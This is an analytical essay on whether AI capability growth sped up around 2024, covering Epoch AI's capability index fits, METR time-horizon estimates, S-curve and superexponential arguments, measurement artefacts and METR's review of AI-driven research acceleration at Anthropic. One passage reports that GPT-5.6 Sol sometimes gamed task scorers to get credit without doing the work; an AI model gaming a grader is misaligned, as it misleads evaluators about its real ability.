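Epoch AI also scored the curves on the next model alone and on models up to three, nine and twelve months ahead. It chose in advance to use six months as the main test, as a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and having only a short record to work with.

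The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, METR's measure and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The ranking of the curves is also informal. To see which curves came close to the winner, Epoch AI ranked them again after dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time in the versions of the data with a value for every day. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It shows whether a single model decided the ranking, but not how the curves would have ranked with a different set of releases.

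The winning curve also had the advantage of hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could have written down a straight line or a quadratic, but would not have known that models from September onwards would need a separate line. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Companies were letting models use more computing power per answer and using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

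Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up consist largely of such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The measures also overlap, since FrontierMath and the mock AIME contribute to both the mathematics index and the ECI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

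The single straight line predicted the WeirdML index best. Models taking WeirdML V2 get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions, which would explain the steady pace. Alternatively, progress on the index may have sped up without the test detecting it, because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

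### Two descriptions of the same index

Epoch AI has described the ECI's speed-up in two other ways. The first is the bend of April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The second, from September 2026, compares reasoning models, which gain 14 points a year, with non-reasoning models, which gain 6.

The evidence for the bend was moderate. Epoch AI compared it with a straight line and found a BIC difference of 3.4, which made the bend about six times as well supported. Someone who had thought the straight line four times as likely as the bend would end up only slightly favouring the bend. The bend had the better BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the record. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

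The interval for the date of the bend ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Those models could still have caused the change, because this fit required the two lines to meet, which tends to date a sudden jump too early.

The September 2026 analysis doesn't require its trend lines to connect. On the day the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line is at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line is at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. The reasoning line is steeper, and if extended backwards it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit with connected lines would therefore tend to put the bend months before the jump, even if reasoning models were responsible for the whole change.

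The two slower slopes also describe different models. The slope of 8 points a year is for the overall record from December 2021 to the bend, while the slope of 6 points a year is for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Five of the ten models on the non-reasoning line came out after o1-mini and never held the overall record, because a reasoning model had already scored higher.

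One entry in the older data may also have moved the bend earlier. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a May 2024 release date. The newer data list two versions of that model, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from September 2024 with 132.7. If the older entry combined the May date with the September version's score, the frontier appeared to rise about four months too early.

### A jump, a bend or both?

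In the newer ECI data, 18 models set an overall record between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The table compares the squared residuals from four fits, each of which allows a different change on 12 September 2024. Smaller numbers mean a closer fit.

| Change allowed | All 18 models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 166.7 | 30.9 |
| Jump only | 132.7 | 15.1 |
| Bend only | 91.1 | 21.1 |
| Jump and new slope | 19.3 | 14.7 |

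With all 18 models included, the fit needs both a jump and a bend. Without GPT-4, a jump alone fits almost as well as a jump with a new slope. The bend-only fit then shows a slowdown, from 21.6 points a year to 14.6, because it has to treat the jump as part of the earlier trend.

GPT-4 has this much influence because the record hardly moved for almost a year after its release, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out, but its score is uncertain by several points in either direction. The case for a jump holds with or without it, but the case for a large change of slope depends on GPT-4 and the models before it. Epoch AI advises caution with ECI scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain.

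If the bend can fall on any date, a bend-only fit to all 18 models has squared residuals of only 31. That close a fit requires a bend before Claude 3 Opus, and the slope after the bend is 15.8 points a year, compared with 14.2 when the fit allows a jump. Treating a jump as part of a bend therefore makes the lasting pace look faster than it is.

Some of the speed-up began before reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, after rising almost not at all the year before. The April 2024 bend is therefore probably not just a side effect of the method.

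Later models provide a new test of whether the faster pace lasted. Epoch AI's first analysis ended in December 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro holding the record. In the newer data, the record rose from that model's 153.1 points to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 less than seven months later. That gain of 9.4 points compares with 8.6 expected at the post-bend slope of 15.5 points a year and 4.6 at the earlier slope of 8.3. The test is rough because it uses only two end points, but the result fits a lasting change of pace much better than a jump followed by a return to the earlier pace.

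### Has an S-curve already turned?

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so its study could not test whether progress is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data support levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizon itself, not its logarithm:

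$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve grows exponentially at first, rises fastest at its turning point, at half the ceiling, and then flattens. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found a turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

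This implies a low ceiling. On METR's old suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes that August. If the curve reached half its ceiling between those dates, the ceiling is about three to four and a half hours.

METR's estimate for the next model already exceeded this ceiling. The last of the 15 models in the fit is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the old suite. The interval around that estimate included values below the ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of almost 12 hours on the new suite. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about seven hours at most. The only estimate close to that is the one for Opus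 4.6 without METR's public tasks, which is 7 hours 11 minutes.

The estimated turning point is so early partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon adds more than 100,000 times as much to the total as a factor-of-two error on GPT-2's two-second horizon. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on models from late 2024 onwards, whose horizons, in minutes, had so far risen in a nearly straight line.

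The same choice makes the S-curve look better than it should. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its trend to logarithms, not to minimize errors in minutes. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that they measured every error on the same AI models they used for the fit.

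### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Their second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for progress to slow. It treats the time horizon as a product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

The base ability $b$ and the reasoning ability $r$ each follow an S-curve over time, and $r$ is zero for models that don't reason. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were running out when reasoning was introduced, and reasoning kept total ability growing. Once the gains from reasoning run out too, progress would stall unless researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

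The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Within this two-part model, S-curves fitted much better than exponential curves, with a mean squared error of 204 against 2,875. The S-curve projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Models released before July 2026 therefore can't show whether the predicted plateau is real, but can show whether the projection was at the right level. Doubling every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives a time horizon of about three hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6's was about four times that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes METR's plot as continuing to rise exponentially up to Claude Mythos in May. After that, the time horizon is a poor measure of progress because of METR's 16-hour limit.

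Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. This product grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. It can never bend upwards on a logarithmic axis, because its slope there is the sum of the slopes of the S-curves' logarithms, and each of those only falls over time. The simplified version therefore can't explain why the trend became steeper in 2024, but the fitted version can, because its reasoning term starts at zero and switches on with the first reasoning models.

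The later conference paper, *Position*, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still puts the turning point in the past. Its stated goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The newer models are strong evidence against the fitted curve but weaker evidence against that broader point. Long before its turning point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so data from that stage contain very little information about the ceiling.

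Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential trend ends eventually, but argues against assuming that it is ending now. One example is official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth in new installations would level off, but growth continued at the same rate. The post recommends predicting when a trend will end by looking at its causes, such as the supply of data centres.

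It suggests a rule of thumb called Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. If a trend has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it lasts at least $s$ more is $T/(T+s)$. If the current trend in AI progress began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. If it began with reasoning models in September 2024, it is only about two years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is about 50%.

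### The case for superexponential growth

Some forecasters think that the time horizon must eventually grow superexponentially. An AI system that could reliably do work that takes a person ten years would probably have most of the skills needed for work that takes 160 years, so it seems odd that getting there should take four more doublings, each as slow as the last. Another argument is that better AI may speed up AI research. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes this as possible but gives a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess.

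These are reasons to expect progress to curve upwards at some point, but they don't show that it has already begun to. Analysts have often claimed more than the data support. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration is increasing. But ordinary exponential growth $e^{kt}$ also has a positive third derivative, $k^3e^{kt}$, so this definition doesn't separate the two. Orban notes that a positive third derivative alone does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. He tested his detection method only on simulated data, where it found 85–95% of the accelerations he had included and raised false alarms in 5–15% of cases.

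In July 2025, *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed* presented METR's change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time as confirmation of the jolting hypothesis. One change can't show that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because a single bend would produce the same two numbers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a single bend, with a fast trend followed by a faster one that began in 2024. Evidence for a continuing upward curve would need at least three successive periods that don't overlap, measured on the same tasks, each with a shorter doubling time than the last.

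Another forum post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential did. A reader found the same mistake that had made the S-curve look better than an exponential. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared their errors on the horizons. When the reader fitted both the same way, the exponential had the lower error, 0.107 compared with 0.141.

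### What the data can say about an upward curve

A more careful comparison leaves the question open. The Bayesian reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that its four curves fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart:

| Curve for ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
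| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The power law could have bent either way, and the fitted curve bent upwards. That is some evidence against a slowdown, but a one-off speed-up within the data would also produce an upward bend. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

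The ECI scores of reasoning models alone offer a cleaner test, because they exclude the jump. If growth were superexponential, the scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models should curve upwards. A quadratic fit suggests that their pace of improvement increases by 2.6 points per year each year, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 8. With less than two years of models, the fit can't distinguish a straight line from the dramatic acceleration at the top of that interval.

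The answer may also depend on the choice of measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with a comparison to people, whose success rate also falls on longer tasks. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which the AI model is still at least as reliable as a person. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

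A human-relative horizon becomes infinite once a model is more reliable than people at every task length, even if the model has improved at a steady rate. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the analyst behind the measure argued that the human-relative trend is probably hyperbolic, while METR's own trends are probably exponential. Both could be true of the same models, because the two measures convert the same success rates into different horizons.

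## Could the measuring scale produce the change?

Stretching part of a chart's vertical axis can bend a straight trend or straighten a bent one. Suppose $c$ is a model's real ability and the chart shows a score $g(c)$, which always rises with ability but not always at the same rate. The slope on the chart is then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

where $g'(c)$ is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The slope ratio on the chart is therefore the true change of pace multiplied by the change in $g'$. If a unit of ability adds twice as many points on the upper half of the scale as on the lower half, steady progress looks like a doubling of the pace. If it adds half as many, a real doubling disappears. The trend line alone can't separate the two factors, because the frontier passes through each part of the scale only once.

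### Capability has no natural unit

A point on a test, unlike a kilogram, can represent different amounts at different places on the scale. The step from four correct answers out of ten to six may be larger or smaller than the step from six to eight, and someone who answers six isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four.

The spacing of the ECI scale comes from its S-curve. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A slightly different S-curve could fit the scores about as well but assign less capability to gains in the last few percentage points. This would change the distances between models while hardly changing their order.

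Using minutes of human work doesn't settle how the scale should be spaced either, even though minutes look like a natural unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a corrected horizon of 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Most people would find the logarithmic description more sensible, which is a good reason to use it, but that preference is a judgement about what capability means rather than a measurement.

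So the measuring scale could have produced the 2024 bends in the capability trends. To show that it did, someone would have to find that the scale is stretched at the scores where the bends appear, and by enough to account for them.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, so AI difficulty plotted against the logarithm of human time is a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the line with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The same curve applied to every model and could take almost any shape as long as it never fell. A second version also let tasks that take humans equally long differ in difficulty.

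The study compared the versions by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both splines did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, but the differences for most individual AI models were too small to be clear.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for an AI model. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart.

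The frontier was in the flat stretch from March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, until late 2024. It had left by December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives o1 a horizon of about 40 minutes. A slope that starts in 2024 therefore starts inside the flat stretch. The horizon doubled 6.0 times between GPT-4o (5 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and 2.6 of those doublings took it from 5 minutes to 30.

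The harshest correction would count growth from 2 to 30 minutes as no progress. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, only the growth from 30 to 320 minutes would count, raising the doubling time from 93 days to 164. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, only the growth up to 2 minutes would count, raising the doubling time from 222 days to 252. The later pace would still be 1.5 times the earlier one, compared with 2.4 times without the correction.

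This correction is almost certainly too harsh, for two reasons. First, the horizon hardly moved between March 2023 and May 2024, then grew about sixfold in the next few months. Both periods fall in the same flat stretch, so if easy doublings explained the fast period, they should have made the slow one fast too.

The study also estimated an ability score for each AI model, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the values on METR's chart, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's method fits each AI model's results across the whole suite, so the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes have only a limited effect on the model's value. In practice, the chart already plots something very close to ability, and the bend remains when ability is plotted instead.

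An $R^2$ of 0.996 over such a wide range still allows small differences. If the scores are spread as widely as the eight METR models in the earlier examples, a typical score differs from its fitted value by about a quarter of a doubling. An error of that size in GPT-4o's value would put the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 anywhere from 89 to 98 days.

The flat stretch matters more for interpreting differences in horizon length as differences in ability. The study's horizon estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Even if one of these models can do tasks three times as long as another can, it may be only slightly more capable.

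The curve could also flatten or steepen again beyond the current tasks, and a straight-line fit would not reveal it. Any slope from the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update will need the same check.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, but often it isn't. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's estimate instead. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* counts 286 successful human attempts behind 97 of the tasks in the first paper, or about three per task, mostly by people in the METR staff's professional network.

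Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had warned that its own intervals were too narrow because it also treated the human times as known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to each model's horizon and then to the doubling time. It allowed for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks with estimated times.

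The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

An error that halves every recorded time lowers the whole trend without changing its slope, just as an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift it. The slope can change only if the percentage error varies with task length.

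ErnestScribbler identified one such error but could not test it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true recent trend would be steeper than the published one.

Pay could have biased the slope in the other direction. Witkin objects that METR paid people $50–100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although bonuses for speed and success countered this incentive. If hourly pay slowed people more on long tasks than on short ones, the recent slope is too steep.

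Applying the factor of 2.3 to Opus 4.5 and leaving GPT-4o unchanged gives a doubling time between them of 78 days if the long tasks' recorded times are too short, and 117 days if they are too long. Even 117 days is well below the 222 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so a tilt this large would change the size of the speedup but not eliminate it.

The choice of success curve can also affect the measured trend. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its S-curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Lowering only Opus 4.5's horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4o from 93 days to 104. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that many different curves fit the success rates and still give an exponential trend.

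### When models outgrow the tasks

These checks work as long as the suite has enough tasks that are too hard for the best models. METR noted in February 2026 that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The longest tasks in the current suite take about 30 hours, and few take more than 16. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the human times for the longest tasks are also more likely to be estimated, not measured, than those for shorter tasks.

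When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, METR's formula extends the success curve beyond them to estimate where it would fall to 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.6 for each doubling of task length, a model that succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 26 hours, and one that succeeds on 80% has a horizon of 79 hours. With only a handful of tasks of that length, one or two results can account for most of the gap between those horizons.

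Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Compared with the January estimate for Opus 4.5, which was released ten weeks earlier, 8 hours would mean a doubling every 125 days, and 20 hours would mean a doubling every 38 days.

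The scoring rules mattered even more than the tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026. The model sometimes cheated by getting credit from a task's automatic scorer without doing the required work. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating counted.

The horizon is lower if cheating attempts count as failures than if they count as successes, and neither rule shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out can also bias the estimate, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, and the remaining attempts would then overstate its ability.

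The table shows how each value affects a recent trend, with the model dated to the end of June 2026. The middle column uses only Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is a least-squares fit to GPT-4o, the four 2025 models from the earlier examples, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubling time since Opus 4.5, days | Doubling time since 2024, days |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 181 | 107 |
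| 71 hours | 57 | 86 |
| Over 270 hours | under 38 | under 75 |

Without GPT-5.6 Sol, the since-2024 fit gives 92 days. Over the short window, including that model can produce either a return to roughly the whole-record pace of 196 days or growth at least five times as fast. Fits over the longer window vary much less, and all of them show faster growth than the whole record.

The scoring rule also determines whether the model is included in a frontier trend. At 11.3 hours, it falls just short of Opus 4.6 and is excluded, but at 71 or 270 hours it sets a record. A trend fitted only to record-setting models would therefore keep the high estimates and discard the low one. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and both high estimates are far above that limit and longer than any task in the suite.

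Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to try one.

### Do the time horizon and the ECI confirm each other?

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. If their errors were unrelated, this would be strong evidence against a measurement artefact, because two scales would be unlikely to inflate gains at the same point by chance. But a single change in how people test AI might have inflated the gains on both.

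METR's first suite combined very short, single-step tasks with longer ones, most of which take people between a minute and five hours. A longer task usually has many steps, so small improvements on each step compound. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task 61% of the time. Long tasks may therefore separate models more sharply than short ones. METR fits a single S-curve to both kinds, so steady progress could appear to speed up as the frontier moves from short tasks to long ones.

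Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Around 2024, many new benchmarks appeared in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the main strengths of reasoning models. The ECI measures whatever its benchmarks have in common, so the new ones may have tilted it towards those strengths. By one estimate, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so it had no such change in mix. It showed no speed-up in Epoch AI's study, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

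If the explanation is right, the two results provide little more evidence than one would. Suppose each bend is six times as likely if progress really sped up as if it didn't. Two independent bends would favour a speed-up by 36 to 1. But if a change in testing that produced one bend would also have produced the other, the second adds almost nothing, and the ratio stays near 6 to 1.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. In a discussion at Transformer, Witkin argued that time horizons from other fields share too many sources of error with METR's to confirm them. Many rely on guessed human times, and AI companies train their models for all of them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful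 in its November tests.

The best reply is that the faster pace also appears without the short tasks. Before adding them, Kwa and colleagues had already found the horizon growing twice as fast among the 2024 models as over the whole period they studied. That comparison uses few models, but the move from single steps to longer tasks can't explain it.

The ECI also has some protection, because its formula gives each benchmark its own sharpness $\alpha_b$. When a new benchmark separates models more sharply, the fit should raise $\alpha_b$ and leave the models' capability estimates unchanged. Some distortion could still reach the index, since real benchmarks don't all follow the same S-curve. But even if the full factor of 1.5 reached it, correcting for that would reduce Epoch AI's slope ratio only from 1.85 to about 1.2.

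The new benchmarks' possible tilt towards mathematics and coding is harder to dismiss, because no setting in the formula corrects for it. If these benchmarks favour the skills that improved fastest, the two indices together are still good evidence of faster progress in those skills, but weak evidence about AI in general.

To avoid these problems, a test of the 2024 bend would need tasks from outside both indices, with the same mix and scoring before and after the bend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the closest recent measure, an estimate of how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

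An S-curve through those two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The conversion is rough because it extends the March curve to tasks shorter than any in the two groups. The five-month doubling time falls between METR's figures of 196 days for the whole record and 89 days since 2024. Naam finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart predicts.

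The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models, so giving them more monitoring tasks would raise the average even if the models didn't improve. These figures begin in March 2026, so they can't show whether the pace changed in 2024.

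## Does a faster slope at one company show acceleration, and was AI the cause?

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed probably came from using AI in its own research. Outsiders can partly check the speedup, because Anthropic publishes scores for the models it releases, but they can check very little of the evidence that AI caused it, because Anthropic kept most of that evidence private. A speedup at one company also doesn't show whether the best available AI is improving any faster.

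### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. A week later they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

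METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

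thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. There is some support for this. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research brings diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, and most of the team changed their minds after seeing the data. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

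Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement adds little, since he was looking at the same data. The company also had an incentive to report fast progress, which investors like, because it was about to sell shares to the public. But it had an incentive to report slower progress too, because its own safety policy calls for stronger precautions once the pace doubles.

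### One rough doubling, two baselines

METR gives two estimates of the speed-up. One is the AECI ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The other is METR's overall judgement that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

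The two estimates are close, but they measure different things. The 1.9 is the average pace on one index in the year after the October 2025 break, divided by the pace before it. "Around twice" is a judgement about the pace at the end of that year, relative to a fixed 19-month baseline. It draws on all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. The range from 1.3 to 3 describes how unsure the team is, not a confidence interval, and the team's members still disagree. Other accounts use different baselines. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, compares the last year with the twelve months before it. The wording is otherwise close to METR's.

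The baseline affects the ratio as much as the recent slope does. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier pace was unusually slow and the company's normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio to the normal pace is only 1.4. METR's reasons why its estimate may be too high include the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to verify and the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

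METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months and growth in the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not yet released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the end of their training as July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

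Because these models come at the end of the record, they could raise the estimate without being far above the earlier trend. With a baseline of 15 points a year, a year at 1.7 times that pace adds 25.5 points and a year at 1.9 times adds 28.5. The difference is 3 points, and Anthropic's 95% interval for Claude Mythos 5 extends about 4 points to either side, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence that the pace increased between the two estimates.

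Dates can matter just as much, because Anthropic uses models before it announces them (six weeks before, in the case of Mythos Preview). A fair comparison has to date released and unreleased models the same way. If an analyst dates released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by the end of their training, the unreleased ones appear too early on the chart and the recent slope comes out too steep. At 29 points a year, roughly the recent slope on METR's chart, six weeks correspond to 3.3 points, slightly more than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

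The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, because the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview. Such a jump would make the fitted slope steeper even if the pace otherwise stayed at 13.6 points a year. If the whole line moved up by Mythos Preview's 5.8 points halfway through the year after October 2025, and the models were evenly spaced, a line with a hinge at October 2025 would be about 1.5 times as steep after the hinge as before it.

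That is the bottom of METR's interval. A jump of this size could explain about half of the measured speed-up, but a ratio of 1.9 requires later models to have kept rising further above the old trend line. Most of those later models are unreleased, so the best evidence against a one-off jump comes from models that only Anthropic and METR can test.

### A jump and a steeper slope

The LessWrong user dprkay tried to separate the jump from the change of slope by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). A jump at Mythos fits the points well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards. dprkay accepts that METR's assessment rules out a jump alone.

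dprkay also expected some delay before a better model speeds up research, because researchers need time to learn how to use it and training the next model takes time too. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 1.69.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's speed-up before the newest models | 1.7 |
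| METR, AECI | after October 2025 with before | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | after Mythos with before | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and ten-week delay | after the delay with before Mythos | 1.69 |

The refits correct METR's 1.9 for the jump, but they also change the baseline. Their "before Mythos" period includes October 2025 to February 2026, which METR counts as part of the fast period. If progress had already sped up by then, the refits compare a fast period with one that is partly fast, and their ratios understate the whole change.

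dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached a doubling only recently. This would reconcile the refits with METR's overall judgement, which is about October. But it means finding a second bend within a single year, using the last few models, and dprkay concedes that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise. Two of the points may not even be separate models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, from which dprkay infers that each is another version of the same base model.

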